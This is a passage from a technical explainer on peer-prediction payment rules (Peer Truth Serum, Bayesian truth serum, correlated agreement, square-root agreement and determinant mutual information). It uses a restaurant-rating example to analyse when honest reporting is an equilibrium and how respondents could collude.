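The higher payment for rare answers also makes lying together more attractive. With R fixed at the restaurant's usual frequencies, the three obvious equilibria pay as follows:

| Equilibrium | Flat agreement | Frequency-weighted payment |
|---|---|---|
| everyone is honest | 0.73 | 1.28 |
| everyone says "liked" | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| everyone says "disliked" | 1.00 | 4.00 |

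Dividing the reward by the answer's known frequency raises the amount honest diners give up by not colluding from 27 cents under flat agreement to $2.72. Multiplying the payments to cover a dollar's worth of effort would raise the reward for everyone saying "disliked" to about $14.29, even if no one ate.

This happens with any fixed R. No match pays more than 1/R(m), where m is the rarest answer. If everyone reports m, every respondent always receives that maximum. Honest respondents receive less on average unless they always match on m or an equally rare answer. Everyone reporting m is also a strict equilibrium, as it is under flat agreement.

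A small group can upset the honest equilibrium. Suppose some diners always say "disliked" and the rest are honest. A satisfied diner gains by also saying "disliked" once she thinks her peer will say it with probability above 0.25. That probability is 0.18 when everyone else is honest, and it passes 0.25 if 9% of the others always say "disliked". With two answers, the share needed to upset honesty can never exceed the frequency of the rarer answer. Honesty is more robust against diners who always say "liked". A disappointed diner stays honest until those diners make up about 46% of the others, compared with about 33% under the logarithmic scores.

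In *Eliciting Truthful Information with the Peer Truth Serum*, Faltings, Radanovic and Jurca report a more reassuring simulation based on air quality data from Strasbourg. Reporting accurate sensor readings remained the most profitable strategy even when a significant number of other participants colluded to report the least likely value. They say a majority of participants would have to collude to game an adapted version of the rule. The participants were simulated, so the results concern what collusion would earn, not whether the owners of real sensors would try it.

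The colluders could also be one person with several accounts. Jurca and Faltings conjectured in 2008 that no honest payment rule of this kind can prevent this without some check on identities. The centre has to pay two strangers who each submit a report, and it can't distinguish them from one person submitting two.

Radanovic and colleagues list two drawbacks of the rule: R has to be known in advance, and participants can collude on the least likely answer. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) also try the Peer Truth Serum as a training reward for language models. They likewise classify honesty under it as an equilibrium but not a focal one.

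### Updating the frequencies from the reports

If the centre recalculates R from the incoming reports, a rare answer becomes common once everyone gives it. Suppose R is based on 100 past reports, 25 of them "disliked", and all new diners say "disliked". The first of them receive $4 each for a match. After n such reports, R("disliked") is (25 + n)/(100 + n), and the payment is its inverse. The payment falls below $1.28, what honest diners earned at the start, after 243 reports.

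The payment then continues to fall towards $1, which is what an uninformed guess would earn. Honest diners' earnings fall towards the same level as they learn how good the restaurant is, so with C fixed at 1, repeating one answer never clearly becomes the worse choice. In Jurca and Faltings's 2008 poll, the scale of the payments also depends on R, the share of "yes" answers. If everyone keeps saying "no", the payment for matching on "no" is cR, which falls towards zero. Honest respondents keep earning something as long as opinions differ, so Jurca and Faltings argue that always giving the same answer eventually pays less than honesty.

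The argument covers only people who stick to one answer. Respondents could instead all report whichever answer is currently rarest and switch when another becomes rarer. At the restaurant, they would say "disliked" until its frequency reached one half and then alternate between the two answers. Every match would pay at least $2, whereas honest diners average $1.28 while R equals the prior. The poll's changing scale doesn't remove this advantage, because switching earns each respondent at least 0.5c there, while honesty at the restaurant's usual frequencies earns about 0.24c.

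The advantage extends to any number of answers. The rarest of k answers has a frequency of at most 1/k, so a match on it pays at least k. When R equals the prior, honest respondents average the sum of Pr(x | x) over all answers, because the prior probability of seeing x cancels the R(x) in the payment. Each term is at most 1, so their average payment can't exceed k. In the restaurant example, the sum is 0.82 + 0.46 = 1.28.

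People can coordinate on switching without secret messages, because everyone can see from the published R which answer to give next. Switching is a strict equilibrium in every round. It can look like helpful reporting, because in both cases people report an answer that R understates. But helpful respondents become honest when R reaches their prior, while switchers keep all answers about equally common whatever the truth is.

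In their 2011 paper, Jurca and Faltings leave collusion as an open problem. They suggest choosing peers at random, searching for suspicious patterns, comparing each report with several others, and relying on the many users who would be honest anyway. Choosing peers at random doesn't help against switching, because any peer will match. Witkowski and Parkes (2013), in *Learning the Prior in Minimal Peer Prediction*, and later Radanovic and colleagues instead estimate the frequencies from reports on many similar tasks.

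## The Bayesian truth serum: asking respondents how common each answer will be

A centre that doesn't know how common each answer is can ask the respondents. Drazen Prelec, a behavioural economist at MIT, built a payment rule on this idea in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each respondent gives her own answer and forecasts what share of respondents will give each possible answer. A disappointed diner might answer "disliked" and forecast that 54% will say "liked" and 46% "disliked". Researchers have since tried the rule in surveys, and Mytsyk and colleagues use it as a training reward for language models.

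### Two scores

The centre pays each respondent for her answer and for her forecast. Let x̄(k) be the share of respondents who answer k. Let ȳ(k) be the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts for k, which means that ln ȳ(k) is the average of the logarithms of those forecasts. The *information score* for answering k is

ln( x̄(k) / ȳ(k) ).

An answer's information score is positive if the answer is more common than respondents predicted, which Prelec calls "surprisingly common". Even a rare answer can meet this condition. If 10% of respondents give an answer and the average forecast was 5%, it scores ln 2 = 0.69. An answer that 80% give scores −0.12 if the average forecast was 90%.

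The *prediction score* of a respondent who forecasts the shares y is

Σ x̄(k) ln( y(k) / x̄(k) ),

summed over all possible answers. It is zero if her forecast is exactly right and negative otherwise. This is the logarithmic scoring rule averaged over everybody's answers, so she does best to forecast what she believes. The centre multiplies the prediction score by a positive weight α and adds it to the information score.

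### The restaurant with a large crowd

Suppose a very large number of diners take part, and all the others answer and forecast honestly. Satisfied diners forecast that 82% will say "liked", and disappointed diners forecast 54%. The average forecast depends on how many diners of each kind there are, and so on whether the restaurant is good or bad:

| Restaurant | Answer | Actual share | Average forecast | Information score |
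|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | "liked" | 90% | 78.6% | 0.135 |
| good | "disliked" | 10% | 19.8% | −0.682 |
| bad | "liked" | 40% | 63.8% | −0.467 |
| bad | "disliked" | 60% | 31.6% | 0.641 |

A disappointed diner thinks the probability that the restaurant is good is 0.28. If she says she disliked her meal, she expects an information score of 0.28 × (−0.682) + 0.72 × 0.641 = 0.27. If she says "liked", she expects −0.30. A satisfied diner, who thinks the probability is 0.84, expects 0.04 if she answers honestly and −0.47 if she lies.

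Both kinds of diner expect their own answer to be surprisingly common. The disappointed diner expects 46% of the crowd to agree with her, but she knows that satisfied diners forecast only 18% for "disliked", so she expects an average forecast of about 31%. The satisfied diner expects 82% to say "liked" and an average forecast of about 77%. Each has had a meal that most of the others don't know about, and she thinks they would raise their forecasts for her answer if they did.

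### Why honesty is an equilibrium

The proof for large populations turns the information score into a forecast of the true shares. These shares, written ω, depend only on whether the restaurant is good or bad in the restaurant example. If everyone else is honest, the share of respondents who answer k is Pr(k | ω), and a respondent who saw j forecasts Pr(k | j). The information score for answering k is therefore the average of ln[Pr(k | ω) / Pr(k | j)] over the other respondents.

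Signals are independent given ω, so by Bayes' rule

Pr(k | ω) / Pr(k | j) = Pr(ω | j, k) / Pr(ω | j).

The right-hand side is the factor by which a person who saw j would raise the probability she gives the truth if she learned that someone else saw k. For example, suppose the restaurant is bad, and a satisfied diner gives that a probability of 0.16. If she learned that another diner disliked his meal, she would raise it to 0.53, a factor of 3.33. At a bad restaurant, 60% of diners dislike their meals, and her forecast was 18%. Dividing 60% by 18% gives the same factor.

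A respondent can't change Pr(ω | j), so she wants the answer k that maximizes the expected value of ln Pr(ω | j, k), the logarithmic score of a forecast of ω based on j and k. If her own signal is s, her belief about ω after learning j is Pr(ω | j, s). The logarithmic rule is strictly proper, so her expected score is highest when the forecast equals this belief, as it does when she answers s. If different signals always lead to different beliefs about ω, every lie lowers her expected score.

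The centre calculates payments from the answers and forecasts alone, so it doesn't need to know the prior. The respondents do need a common prior, because the proof assumes that everyone who saw j makes the same forecast. They must also be Bayesian, care only about their expected payment, and receive signals that are independent given the true shares. The crowd must be large enough that the shares match the true probabilities and no single answer or forecast affects them.

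Asking for shares is also much easier on respondents than asking for the whole prior. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities*, mention asking everyone to state the full prior and punishing those who disagree with the rest. They reject this because most people's statements would differ, so the centre would have to punish nearly everyone.

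The proof doesn't use the self-predicting condition, so the diner who reported her bland meal as spoiled under frequency-weighted payment now does best by reporting it honestly. She expects an information score of 0.05 for "bland", −0.03 for "spoiled" and −0.09 for "fine". Spoiled meals are still better evidence of a careless kitchen, but reporting one scores much lower if the kitchen is competent, and she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it is.

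### What respondents earn by lying together

If everyone says "liked" and forecasts that 100% will say it, the actual share equals the forecast, so the information score is ln 1 = 0. The prediction score is also zero. Respondents also earn zero if they all say "disliked" and forecast that everyone will. By contrast, flat agreement and frequency-weighted payment always gave the highest available payment for some unanimous answer.

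A diner who chooses a different answer from everyone else in such a crowd picks one whose actual and forecast shares are both zero. Cvitanić and colleagues adopt the convention that she then scores zero as well, so she neither gains nor loses by deviating. Unanimity is therefore an equilibrium, but not a strict one. They also show that if payments sum to zero and nobody randomises, every strict equilibrium is either truthful or a relabelling equilibrium.

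Prelec's claim about the other equilibria covers only the information score. He claims that none of them gives any respondent a higher expected information score than the truthful equilibrium does. This is because the score measures how much the others could learn about the true shares from an answer, and they can't learn more from an answer than from the signal behind it. But another equilibrium can give the same expected information score as the truthful one, as the relabelling equilibrium does.

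The claim doesn't extend to the total payment, which includes the prediction score. Averaged over all respondents, the information score is Σ x̄(k) ln(x̄(k)/ȳ(k)), and the prediction score is the negative of this. The average total is therefore (1 − α) times the average information score, whatever people report. Unanimity gives diners a total of zero, while honest diners have an average information score of 0.097. Honesty therefore pays more than unanimity on average if α is below 1, the same if α is 1, and less if α is above 1.

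The two kinds of diner have conflicting interests, which the averages don't show. With α = 1, a disappointed diner expects a total of 0.16 from honesty and a satisfied diner expects −0.05. The satisfied diners, who are three quarters of the total, would therefore be slightly better off if everyone said "liked". Prelec's result still holds for them, since their expected information score of 0.04 is above zero, but they lose more than that on their forecasts. They prefer honesty only if α is below about 0.43.

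When α = 1, the payments always sum to zero, so the centre needs no budget. The totals also show who was better informed. In the truthful equilibrium, a respondent's total equals the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true shares, minus the average of that logarithm over all respondents. If the restaurant is bad, disappointed diners score 0.60 and satisfied diners score −0.90. The difference of 1.50 is ln(0.72/0.16), because disappointed diners gave the truth a probability of 0.72 and satisfied diners gave it 0.16.

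Cvitanić and colleagues suggest that a company could use these scores in a first round of market research to find the people worth asking again. They also prove that, under some smoothness conditions, only payments of this logarithmic form can make honest respondents' pay depend on the probability that each gave to the true shares. They warn, though, that the scores identify people who are good at judging what others will answer. In a survey of economists about inflation, those people may not be the best judges of inflation.

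### Small groups and extreme forecasts

In a small group, the Bayesian truth serum can reward a dishonest report more than an honest one. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three respondents who each receive a high or low signal about a product. The product is good with probability 0.7, and a respondent gets a high signal with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.1 if it is bad. A respondent with a high signal expects a payment of −0.450 if she is honest, which means she would have to pay the centre to take part, and 0.298 if she reports a low signal.

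The restaurant example uses Prelec's version for finite groups, which compares a respondent with each of the others in turn. Each comparison leaves out the two people involved and adds one imaginary answer of each kind, so that no share is zero. With three diners, this leaves one real answer and two imaginary ones, so the share of "disliked" is either one third or two thirds. If the remaining diner was satisfied, the share is one third and she forecast 0.18. If she was disappointed, the share is two thirds and she forecast 0.46. "Disliked" is therefore surprisingly common in both cases, and satisfied diners do better by saying it.

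As the group grows, the imaginary answers matter less. If everyone forecasts honestly, a satisfied diner has an incentive to lie in a group of nine but not in a group of ten. This threshold depends on the prior, which the centre doesn't know, so the centre can't tell how many people to recruit.

Sources differ on whether a finite group can be large enough. Witkowski and Parkes report a comment by Prelec that his result also holds for suitably large finite groups, while Cvitanić and colleagues say that the serum isn't truthful with finitely many respondents. With the formula above, the disagreement hardly matters in large groups. The imaginary answers pull the best forecast towards one half, but the effect shrinks as the group grows. A satisfied diner whose honest forecast for "liked" is 82% should forecast 76% in a group of ten and 81.9% in a group of 1,000.

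The logarithms also make the scores unbounded. If a diner forecasts that 0% will say "disliked" and somebody does, her prediction score is minus infinity. Her forecast also makes the geometric mean of the forecasts for "disliked" zero, so everyone who said "disliked" gets an infinitely high information score. A centre that pays money would have to set a minimum forecast above 0% or limit the payments.

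Forecasting is also extra work for respondents. A yes-or-no question requires one percentage, but a question with ten answers requires nine, and respondents may have little idea about most of them. The centre also can't publish partial results while the poll is open, since later respondents could copy them into their forecasts.

### The robust version

Witkowski and Parkes designed their *robust Bayesian truth serum* for small groups. It collects the same answers and forecasts, but honesty is a strict equilibrium with three or more respondents. The centre still doesn't need to know the prior. The main restriction is that the question can have only two possible answers.

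To score a diner, the centre picks two others, a reference and a peer. It then does the following:

1. It takes the reference's forecast y that a diner will say "liked".
2. It moves the forecast up by δ if the diner being scored said "liked", and down by δ if she said "disliked". The shift δ is the smaller of y and 1 − y, so the result stays between 0 and 1.
3. It scores this adjusted forecast, which Witkowski and Parkes call a *shadow* forecast, against the peer's answer. This is her information score.
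4. It scores her own forecast against the same answer. This is her prediction score.

Both scores use a quadratic rule, which gives a forecast y a score of 2y − y² if the peer says "liked" and 1 − y² if the peer says "disliked". If a respondent believes the probability of "liked" is p and the centre scores y instead of p, her expected score falls by (p − y)². She therefore prefers whichever of two forecasts is closer to her belief. The method depends on this property, which the logarithmic rule lacks.

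The diner doesn't see the reference's forecast, but her answer turns out to be right for either forecast that an honest reference could make. The beliefs below are the probabilities she would give to the peer saying "liked" if she also knew what the reference had experienced:

| Reference's meal | Reference's forecast | Shadow for "liked" | Shadow for "disliked" | Belief if satisfied | Belief if disappointed |
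|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| liked | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| disliked | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

A satisfied diner's belief is closer to the shadow for "liked" in both rows, and a disappointed diner's belief is closer to the shadow for "disliked". The average information score for a disappointed diner is 0.71 if she is honest and 0.54 if she lies. For a satisfied diner, it is 0.82 if she is honest and 0.76 if she lies.

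This works for any common prior under which signals are informative. The reference's forecast is based on one meal. The diner would start from the same meal and add her own, which moves her belief above the forecast if she liked her meal and below it if she didn't. The two shadows are the same distance above and below the forecast, so the one on the same side as her belief is always closer to her belief.

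The exact size of the shift δ doesn't affect whether honesty is the best strategy, but it does affect how much honesty raises the expected score. For a belief p and a reference forecast y, the expected scores of the two answers differ by 4δ(p − y), so the incentive is proportional to δ. In a technical report with the same title, Witkowski and Parkes use a shift half as large, which cuts the gain from honesty in their example with the high and low signals from 0.126 to 0.063.

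Each respondent's total score is between 0 and 2, so nobody has to pay the centre and a forecast of 0% can't cause an unlimited loss. The centre can also score respondents in groups of three and publish each group's answers before the next group begins.

The robust version lacks the original serum's protection against unanimous answers. If everyone says "liked" and forecasts 100%, both the shadow forecasts and the diners' own forecasts are exactly right, so everyone earns the maximum of 2, while honest diners average 1.62. Witkowski and Parkes offer a partial remedy for groups of four or more. The centre sets aside a fixed sum, excludes one respondent at random, pays the others according to their scores, and gives the excluded person whatever is left. Because the group's total is fixed, lying together earns respondents the same on average as honesty.

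With three or more possible answers, moving a forecast up or down is no longer enough. A bland meal should raise the forecast for "bland" and also change the balance between "spoiled" and "fine", but the centre doesn't know in which direction. Radanovic and Faltings (2013) extended the guarantee for small groups to questions with more than two answers. Cvitanić and colleagues list that work and a 2014 paper by the same two researchers among the methods that are truthful for any number of respondents.

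### Forecasting before the meal

Both versions of the serum still require a common prior. Take again the diner whose friend's praise raised her prior for a good restaurant to 0.95, while everyone else's is 0.7, and suppose she dislikes her meal. If the reference disliked his, she puts the chance that the peer liked the meal at 0.57, above the reference's forecast of 0.54. If the reference liked his, she puts it at 0.84, above his forecast of 0.82. In both cases, she does better under the robust version by saying "liked".

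The centre could instead compare two forecasts from the same respondent. In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, Witkowski and Parkes ask each respondent for one forecast before she receives her signal and another afterwards. If the second forecast is higher, the centre infers that she had a good experience, and if it is lower, a bad one. It infers her peer's experience in the same way and scores both of her forecasts against it. The diner with the enthusiastic friend would forecast 0.875 before the meal and 0.78 after disliking it, so the centre would correctly infer a bad experience.

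Each respondent may have her own prior and doesn't need to know anyone else's. Her two forecasts affect only her own scores, and she earns the most from each by stating what she believes when she makes it. Two respondents are enough, but the question must again have only two answers.

The centre has to collect the first forecast before the experience. Diners with different priors can hold the same belief after opposite meals, so the second forecast alone doesn't show which meal a diner had. If the centre asked for both forecasts after the meal, a diner could make up the first one. A travel site could ask at booking and again after the stay, and a conference could ask reviewers after the abstract and again after the full paper. This doesn't work for an opinion poll, because people already hold their opinions when they arrive.

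To spare respondents the second forecast, Witkowski and Parkes also give a version that, after the experience, asks only for an answer. In its simplest form, the centre takes a weighted average of the respondent's first forecast and her answer, counting "liked" as 1 and "disliked" as 0, and scores that average with the quadratic rule. Suppose a diner with the usual prior forecasts 0.75 and the centre gives her answer a weight of 0.28. If she says "liked", the average is 0.72 × 0.75 + 0.28 = 0.82. If she says "disliked", it is 0.72 × 0.75 = 0.54. These are exactly her beliefs after a good and a bad meal.

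Honesty is best for her at any weight below twice the gap between her two possible beliefs, which here means below 0.56. With a weight of 0.7, an honest answer would move the forecast much too far. She would do better to forecast 0.17 before the meal and then say "liked" whatever happened, since the weighted average would be 0.3 × 0.17 + 0.7 = 0.75, her honest forecast before eating. The centre therefore has to know the least that an experience could change each respondent's beliefs. The version with two forecasts doesn't require this knowledge.

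Neither version prevents respondents from lying together. With a weight of 0.28, honest diners earn 0.83 on average. If all the diners forecast 100% before the meal and say "liked" afterwards, they each earn 1, the maximum reward.

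## Estimating answer frequencies from many tasks

A centre that wants ratings of one restaurant has to know how common each answer is or ask the diners to forecast it. If it wants ratings of a hundred restaurants, it can estimate how common each answer is by counting the answers across all of them. Suppose each restaurant is good with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and at least two diners rate each one. In this literature, each restaurant is a *task*.

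Two honest diners who ate at the same restaurant give the same answer 73% of the time. Some of those matches would happen anyway, because most diners like their meals. To find out how many, the centre can compare two diners' reports on different restaurants. Both say "liked" with probability 0.75² = 0.5625 and both say "disliked" with probability 0.25² = 0.0625, so they match 62.5% of the time. Diners who always say "liked" match 100% of the time, whether they are reporting on the same restaurant or different ones.

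### Subtracting the matches that happen by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, address work such as image labelling and peer grading in large online courses. The quality of a judgement depends on the effort behind it, and the centre can observe neither the effort nor the right answer. For questions with two possible answers, their rule pays a respondent a dollar if her report matches her peer's on a shared task, and takes a dollar away if her report on a second task matches her peer's report on a third. Honest diners earn an average of 0.73 − 0.625 = 0.105 dollars, while diners who all give the same answer earn 1 − 1 = 0.

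Kong, Ma and Wu (2019), in *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust*, give a version that averages over all the tasks two people share. The payment is the proportion of these tasks on which their answers match, minus the proportion of matches when one person's answer on each task is compared with the other's answers on different tasks. Up to scale, each report therefore earns 1 if the peer gave the same answer for the same restaurant and 0 otherwise, minus the share of the peer's other reports that give that answer.

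If the other diners are honest, a disappointed diner can expect to earn 0.46 − 0.25 = 0.21 for saying "disliked" and 0.54 − 0.75 = −0.21 for saying "liked". A satisfied diner can expect 0.07 for saying "liked" and −0.07 for saying "disliked". As with frequency-weighted payment, a diner does best to report the answer that her meal made more likely, even if the other answer is still more common.

In the averaged version, a diner who always says "liked" earns exactly zero, whatever her peer does. If the peer said "liked" for 60 of 100 restaurants, she matches him on 60% of the shared tasks and on 60% of the pairs of different tasks.

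Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule requires only that every two respondents' signals be positively correlated, with no other assumption about how the answers are related. Honest reporting then pays strictly more than any other equilibrium, except the one in which everyone swaps the two answers.

### Taking the frequencies from the batch

Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca instead changed the Peer Truth Serum, which pays 1/R(x) for a match on x. In their Peer Truth Serum for Crowdsourcing, R(x) is the frequency of x among all reports in the batch except the respondent's own. A match on x pays 1/R(x) − 1 and a mismatch pays −1, and the centre can multiply both payments by a constant. If diners report honestly, a match on "liked" pays 0.33 and a match on "disliked" pays 3.

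A diner who hasn't eaten expects a reward of R(x) × 1/R(x) − 1 = 0 whichever answer x she gives. A disappointed diner expects 0.46/0.25 − 1 = 0.84 if she is honest and −0.28 if she lies. A satisfied diner expects 0.09 if she is honest and −0.28 if she lies. Honest diners who have eaten expect 0.28 on average.

With a fixed R, diners could earn $4 each by all saying "disliked". Now, if they all do this, R("disliked") rises to 1 and each match pays 1/1 − 1 = 0. Everyone saying "disliked" is still a strict equilibrium, because a diner who said "liked" instead would lose a dollar.

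Under this rule, honesty also remains the best choice when more of the other diners are dishonest. With R fixed, it stopped being best for satisfied diners once 9% of the others always said "disliked". Now, if half of the others always say it, a satisfied diner expects her peer to say "disliked" with probability 0.59, but that answer's frequency in the batch is 0.625. She therefore expects to lose 0.06 by saying "disliked" and to gain 0.09 by being honest. Radanovic and colleagues show that even a small proportion of honest workers is enough to make honesty the best answer. But the incentive shrinks as that proportion falls, so the centre may have to scale up the payments to compensate workers for their effort.

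Each respondent needs to do only one task, so the method works for diners who each ate one meal. The batch can also be fairly small. If R comes from the peer's report and 19 reports on other restaurants, a diner who says "disliked" without eating loses 0.003 on average instead of breaking even. With only four other reports, she loses 0.24, because her peer's own "disliked" makes up a fifth of the batch and lowers the reward for matching it.

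With three or more possible answers, the rule still works only if the self-predicting condition holds. It therefore fails in the earlier example of the careless and competent kitchens, where a diner with a bland meal can expect a higher reward for calling it spoiled.

### More than two answers

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule fails for the same kitchens in a different way. The table below shows the Delta matrix. Each entry is the probability that two diners at the same restaurant have a given pair of meals, minus the probability of that pair for two diners at different restaurants.

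| First diner's meal | Peer's meal: bland | Peer's meal: spoiled | Peer's meal: fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| bland | +0.0100 | +0.0040 | −0.0140 |
| spoiled | +0.0040 | +0.0016 | −0.0056 |
| fine | −0.0140 | −0.0056 | +0.0196 |

If the centre subtracts the matches expected by chance, honest diners earn an average reward of 0.0312, the sum of the diagonal. But a diner with a spoiled meal expects 0.067 for calling it bland and only 0.027 for reporting it truthfully. If all diners call spoiled meals bland, their average reward rises to 0.0392.

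Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, solve this with the *correlated agreement* mechanism, which rewards any pair of positively correlated answers, even if the answers differ. "Bland" and "spoiled" count as agreeing because their entry in the table is positive. As before, the centre subtracts the agreement between reports on different tasks. When there are only two possible answers and agents' answers are positively correlated, the rule is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

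No strategy earns more on average than honesty. The average payment is the sum of the table's entries over all pairs of meals that lead to a reward. Honest diners are rewarded for exactly the pairs with positive entries, which sum to 0.0392. Any other strategy omits a positive entry, includes a negative one, or gives the same sum. A diner who always gives the same answer earns zero on average, because every row of the table counts equally for her and each column sums to zero.

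Shnayder and colleagues call this *informed truthfulness*: no strategies earn more in equilibrium than honesty, and honesty earns strictly more than any strategy that ignores the signals. The stronger property, *strong truthfulness*, also requires honesty to earn strictly more than every other strategy that uses the signals, except those that only relabel them. In the kitchen example, a diner with a spoiled meal loses nothing by calling it bland, since both answers agree with the same reports. The centre can therefore rely on the reports to separate complaints from satisfied diners, but not to identify the kind of complaint. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honesty is strictly best if no two rows and no two columns of the table have the same pattern of signs.

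The centre needs to know only the signs of the correlations, and if it does, two shared tasks are enough. If it doesn't, it can estimate the signs from reports on many tasks, and Shnayder and colleagues show that informed truthfulness then holds approximately. A sign is hardest to estimate when the correlation is weak. In 1,000 restaurants with two diners each, the centre would expect about 5.2 pairs of spoiled meals, against 3.6 by chance, and could easily get the sign wrong. But the mistake would matter little, because a diner could gain only 0.0016 on average by calling her spoiled meals bland. Diners also couldn't profit much by misleading the centre about the signs, since no choice of signs pays them more than 0.0392 on average.

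### The square-root agreement rule

*The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (Kamble et al., 2015) also scales the reward for a match, but by a different frequency. The centre uses many tasks to estimate P(x, x), the probability that two people who do the same task both report x. A match on x pays 1/√P(x, x), and a mismatch pays nothing.

At the restaurants, both diners say "liked" 61.5% of the time and both say "disliked" 11.5% of the time. A match on "liked" therefore pays 1/√0.615 = 1.28 and a match on "disliked" pays 1/√0.115 = 2.95. A disappointed diner expects 0.46 × 2.95 = 1.36 if she is honest and 0.54 × 1.28 = 0.69 if she lies. A satisfied diner expects 1.05 if she is honest and 0.53 if she lies.

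Honest diners earn an average of Σ P(x, x)/√P(x, x) = Σ √P(x, x) = 0.784 + 0.339 = 1.12, where the sum is over the answers x. If everyone gives the same answer, P(x, x) is 1 for that answer, so each diner earns 1.

The rule doesn't need the self-predicting condition. Suppose diners' experiences are independent given the restaurant's quality θ, and let p_x(θ) be the probability of experience x at that quality. The probability that one diner has experience x and another has experience y is then the average of p_x p_y over all restaurants, written E[p_x p_y]. Consider a diner who reports y whenever she experiences x, while the others are honest. Those reports contribute E[p_x p_y]/√E[p_y²] to her average payment. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that

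E[p_x p_y] ≤ √E[p_x²] × √E[p_y²],

so the contribution is at most √E[p_x²]. This is exactly what she would get from reporting x. The two are equal only if p_x and p_y rise and fall in proportion, in which case x and y give the same information about the restaurant.

The rule therefore works for the kitchens. A diner with a bland meal expects a reward of 1.05 for answering "bland", 1.02 for "spoiled" and 0.91 for "fine". For a diner with a spoiled meal, the expected rewards for the same answers are 1.16, 1.20 and 0.83. Both do best by answering honestly, although giving the other complaint would lower their expected reward only slightly.

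A similar argument applies when everyone lies in the same way. If all diners merge two answers into one, the square root for the merged answer can't exceed the sum of the two separate square roots, so they earn no more than they would by answering honestly.

The proof assumes that the diners have the same tastes, meaning that p_x is the same function for all of them. If one of two diners is much harder to please, P(x, x) no longer equals E[p_x²] for either of them. Kamble and colleagues mention a variant of correlated agreement that handles such differences by first sorting respondents into clusters, which also reduces the number of reports needed.

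The rules differ in how much they pay people who do nothing. The last column of the table assumes that the centre scales the payments to cover a dollar's worth of effort per meal and adds a constant so that nobody has to pay.

| Rule | Honest diners average | Everyone gives the same answer | Honest diner's average pay for a dollar of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0.105 | 0 | $10.52 |
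| Peer Truth Serum for Crowdsourcing | 0.28 | 0 | $4.57 |
| Square-root agreement | 1.12 | 1 | $9.11 |

In each row, a diner who reports without eating receives a dollar less than the amount in the last column. If the centre omits the constant, it pays honest diners only a dollar on average under the first two rules. But individual diners may then owe it money, and people who would click through without reading have no reason to take part.

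### Paying for shared information

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* explains why rules that look different have similar properties. The centre should pay each respondent according to how much information her reports contain about her peer's reports. The standard measure of this is Shannon's *mutual information*, but the framework allows any measure that meets certain conditions. The two most important are that the measure is zero when the reports are independent and that *garbling* the reports never increases it.

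Garbling a signal means turning it into a report by a rule that may involve chance but uses nothing else about the task. Every way of lying about a meal is a garbling, and so is giving the same answer every time. So if garbling can't raise the payment, a diner can't do better than report honestly. Suppose she admits only half of her bad meals and says "liked" after the other half. Her reports then contain less information about her peer's, and her average payment under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule falls from 0.105 to 0.0525.

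That 0.105 is one of the permitted measures, the total variation distance between the actual probabilities of each pair of answers and the probabilities they would have if the two reports were independent. The 0.0392 that diners earn under correlated agreement is the same measure for the kitchens.

The original method by Miller and colleagues can also be described in terms of mutual information. The logarithmic score for forecasting a peer's answer averages −0.562 when the centre uses only the restaurants' reputation, and −0.526 when it also uses an honest diner's report. The improvement of 0.036 is the Shannon mutual information between the two diners' reports.

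If the centre has enough tasks to measure the information exactly, a payment of this kind is *dominantly truthful*, meaning that honesty gives a respondent the highest expected payment whatever strategies the others use. If the others' reports are uninformative, she earns zero whatever she does, so honesty is only tied for best. Swapping the answers loses no information, so relabelling equilibria pay as much as honesty.

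### How many tasks are enough?

Shannon's measure depends on logarithms of probabilities, and no payment rule based on a fixed number of tasks can match it exactly on average. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a measure that works with finitely many tasks. *Determinant mutual information* uses the determinant of the table of joint probabilities. For two answers this is

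P(liked, liked) × P(disliked, disliked) − P(liked, disliked) × P(disliked, liked).

For the restaurants, the determinant is 0.615 × 0.115 − 0.135² = 0.0525. It is zero whenever the reports are independent. If a diner garbles her reports, the determinant is multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Its square therefore can't increase, so the centre bases payments on the square.

Aznag and colleagues work out the payments with the least variance. For two answers and four tasks, the payment depends only on how often each pair of reports occurs:

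- If the two diners both liked two of the restaurants and both disliked the other two, each earns 8/3. They also earn 8/3 if they disagreed about all four, with each of them liking two.
- If all four possible pairs occur once, each loses 4/3.
- In all other cases, they earn nothing.

Honest diners receive an average of 0.044, and the centre doesn't need to know the prior or the signs of any correlations. But with four restaurants, no payment is made about 94% of the time. To cover $1 of effort for each of the four meals, the centre would have to multiply the payments by about 91. A diner would then receive $242 about 3% of the time and owe $121 about as often.

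No rule can give the same guarantee with fewer tasks. Aznag and colleagues prove that with three or fewer tasks, the only measure that meets the conditions is always zero. With two answers and four or five tasks, determinant mutual information and its multiples are the only nonzero measures that meet them. With six tasks, other measures also meet them.

The proof starts from the fact that the probability of any sequence of reports on k tasks is a product of k entries of the joint table. The average payment is therefore a polynomial of degree at most k in those entries. With two answers, it has to be zero wherever the determinant is zero, so the determinant must be a factor. A single factor would make the payment change sign as the determinant passed through zero, but the average payment can't be negative, since a respondent can always get zero by ignoring her signals. The determinant must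 therefore appear squared, and its square has degree four, so k must be at least four.

*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends this to any number of answers. If both respondents choose among n answers, 2n tasks are necessary and sufficient. If one respondent rates from one to five stars and the other only says yes or no, the conditions require the average payment to the person with more possible answers to be zero.

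These theorems are consistent with the rules that work with two tasks, because the minimum of 2n applies to a rule that has to make honesty best for every possible relationship between the signals. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume positive correlation, and correlated agreement assumes that the centre knows the signs.

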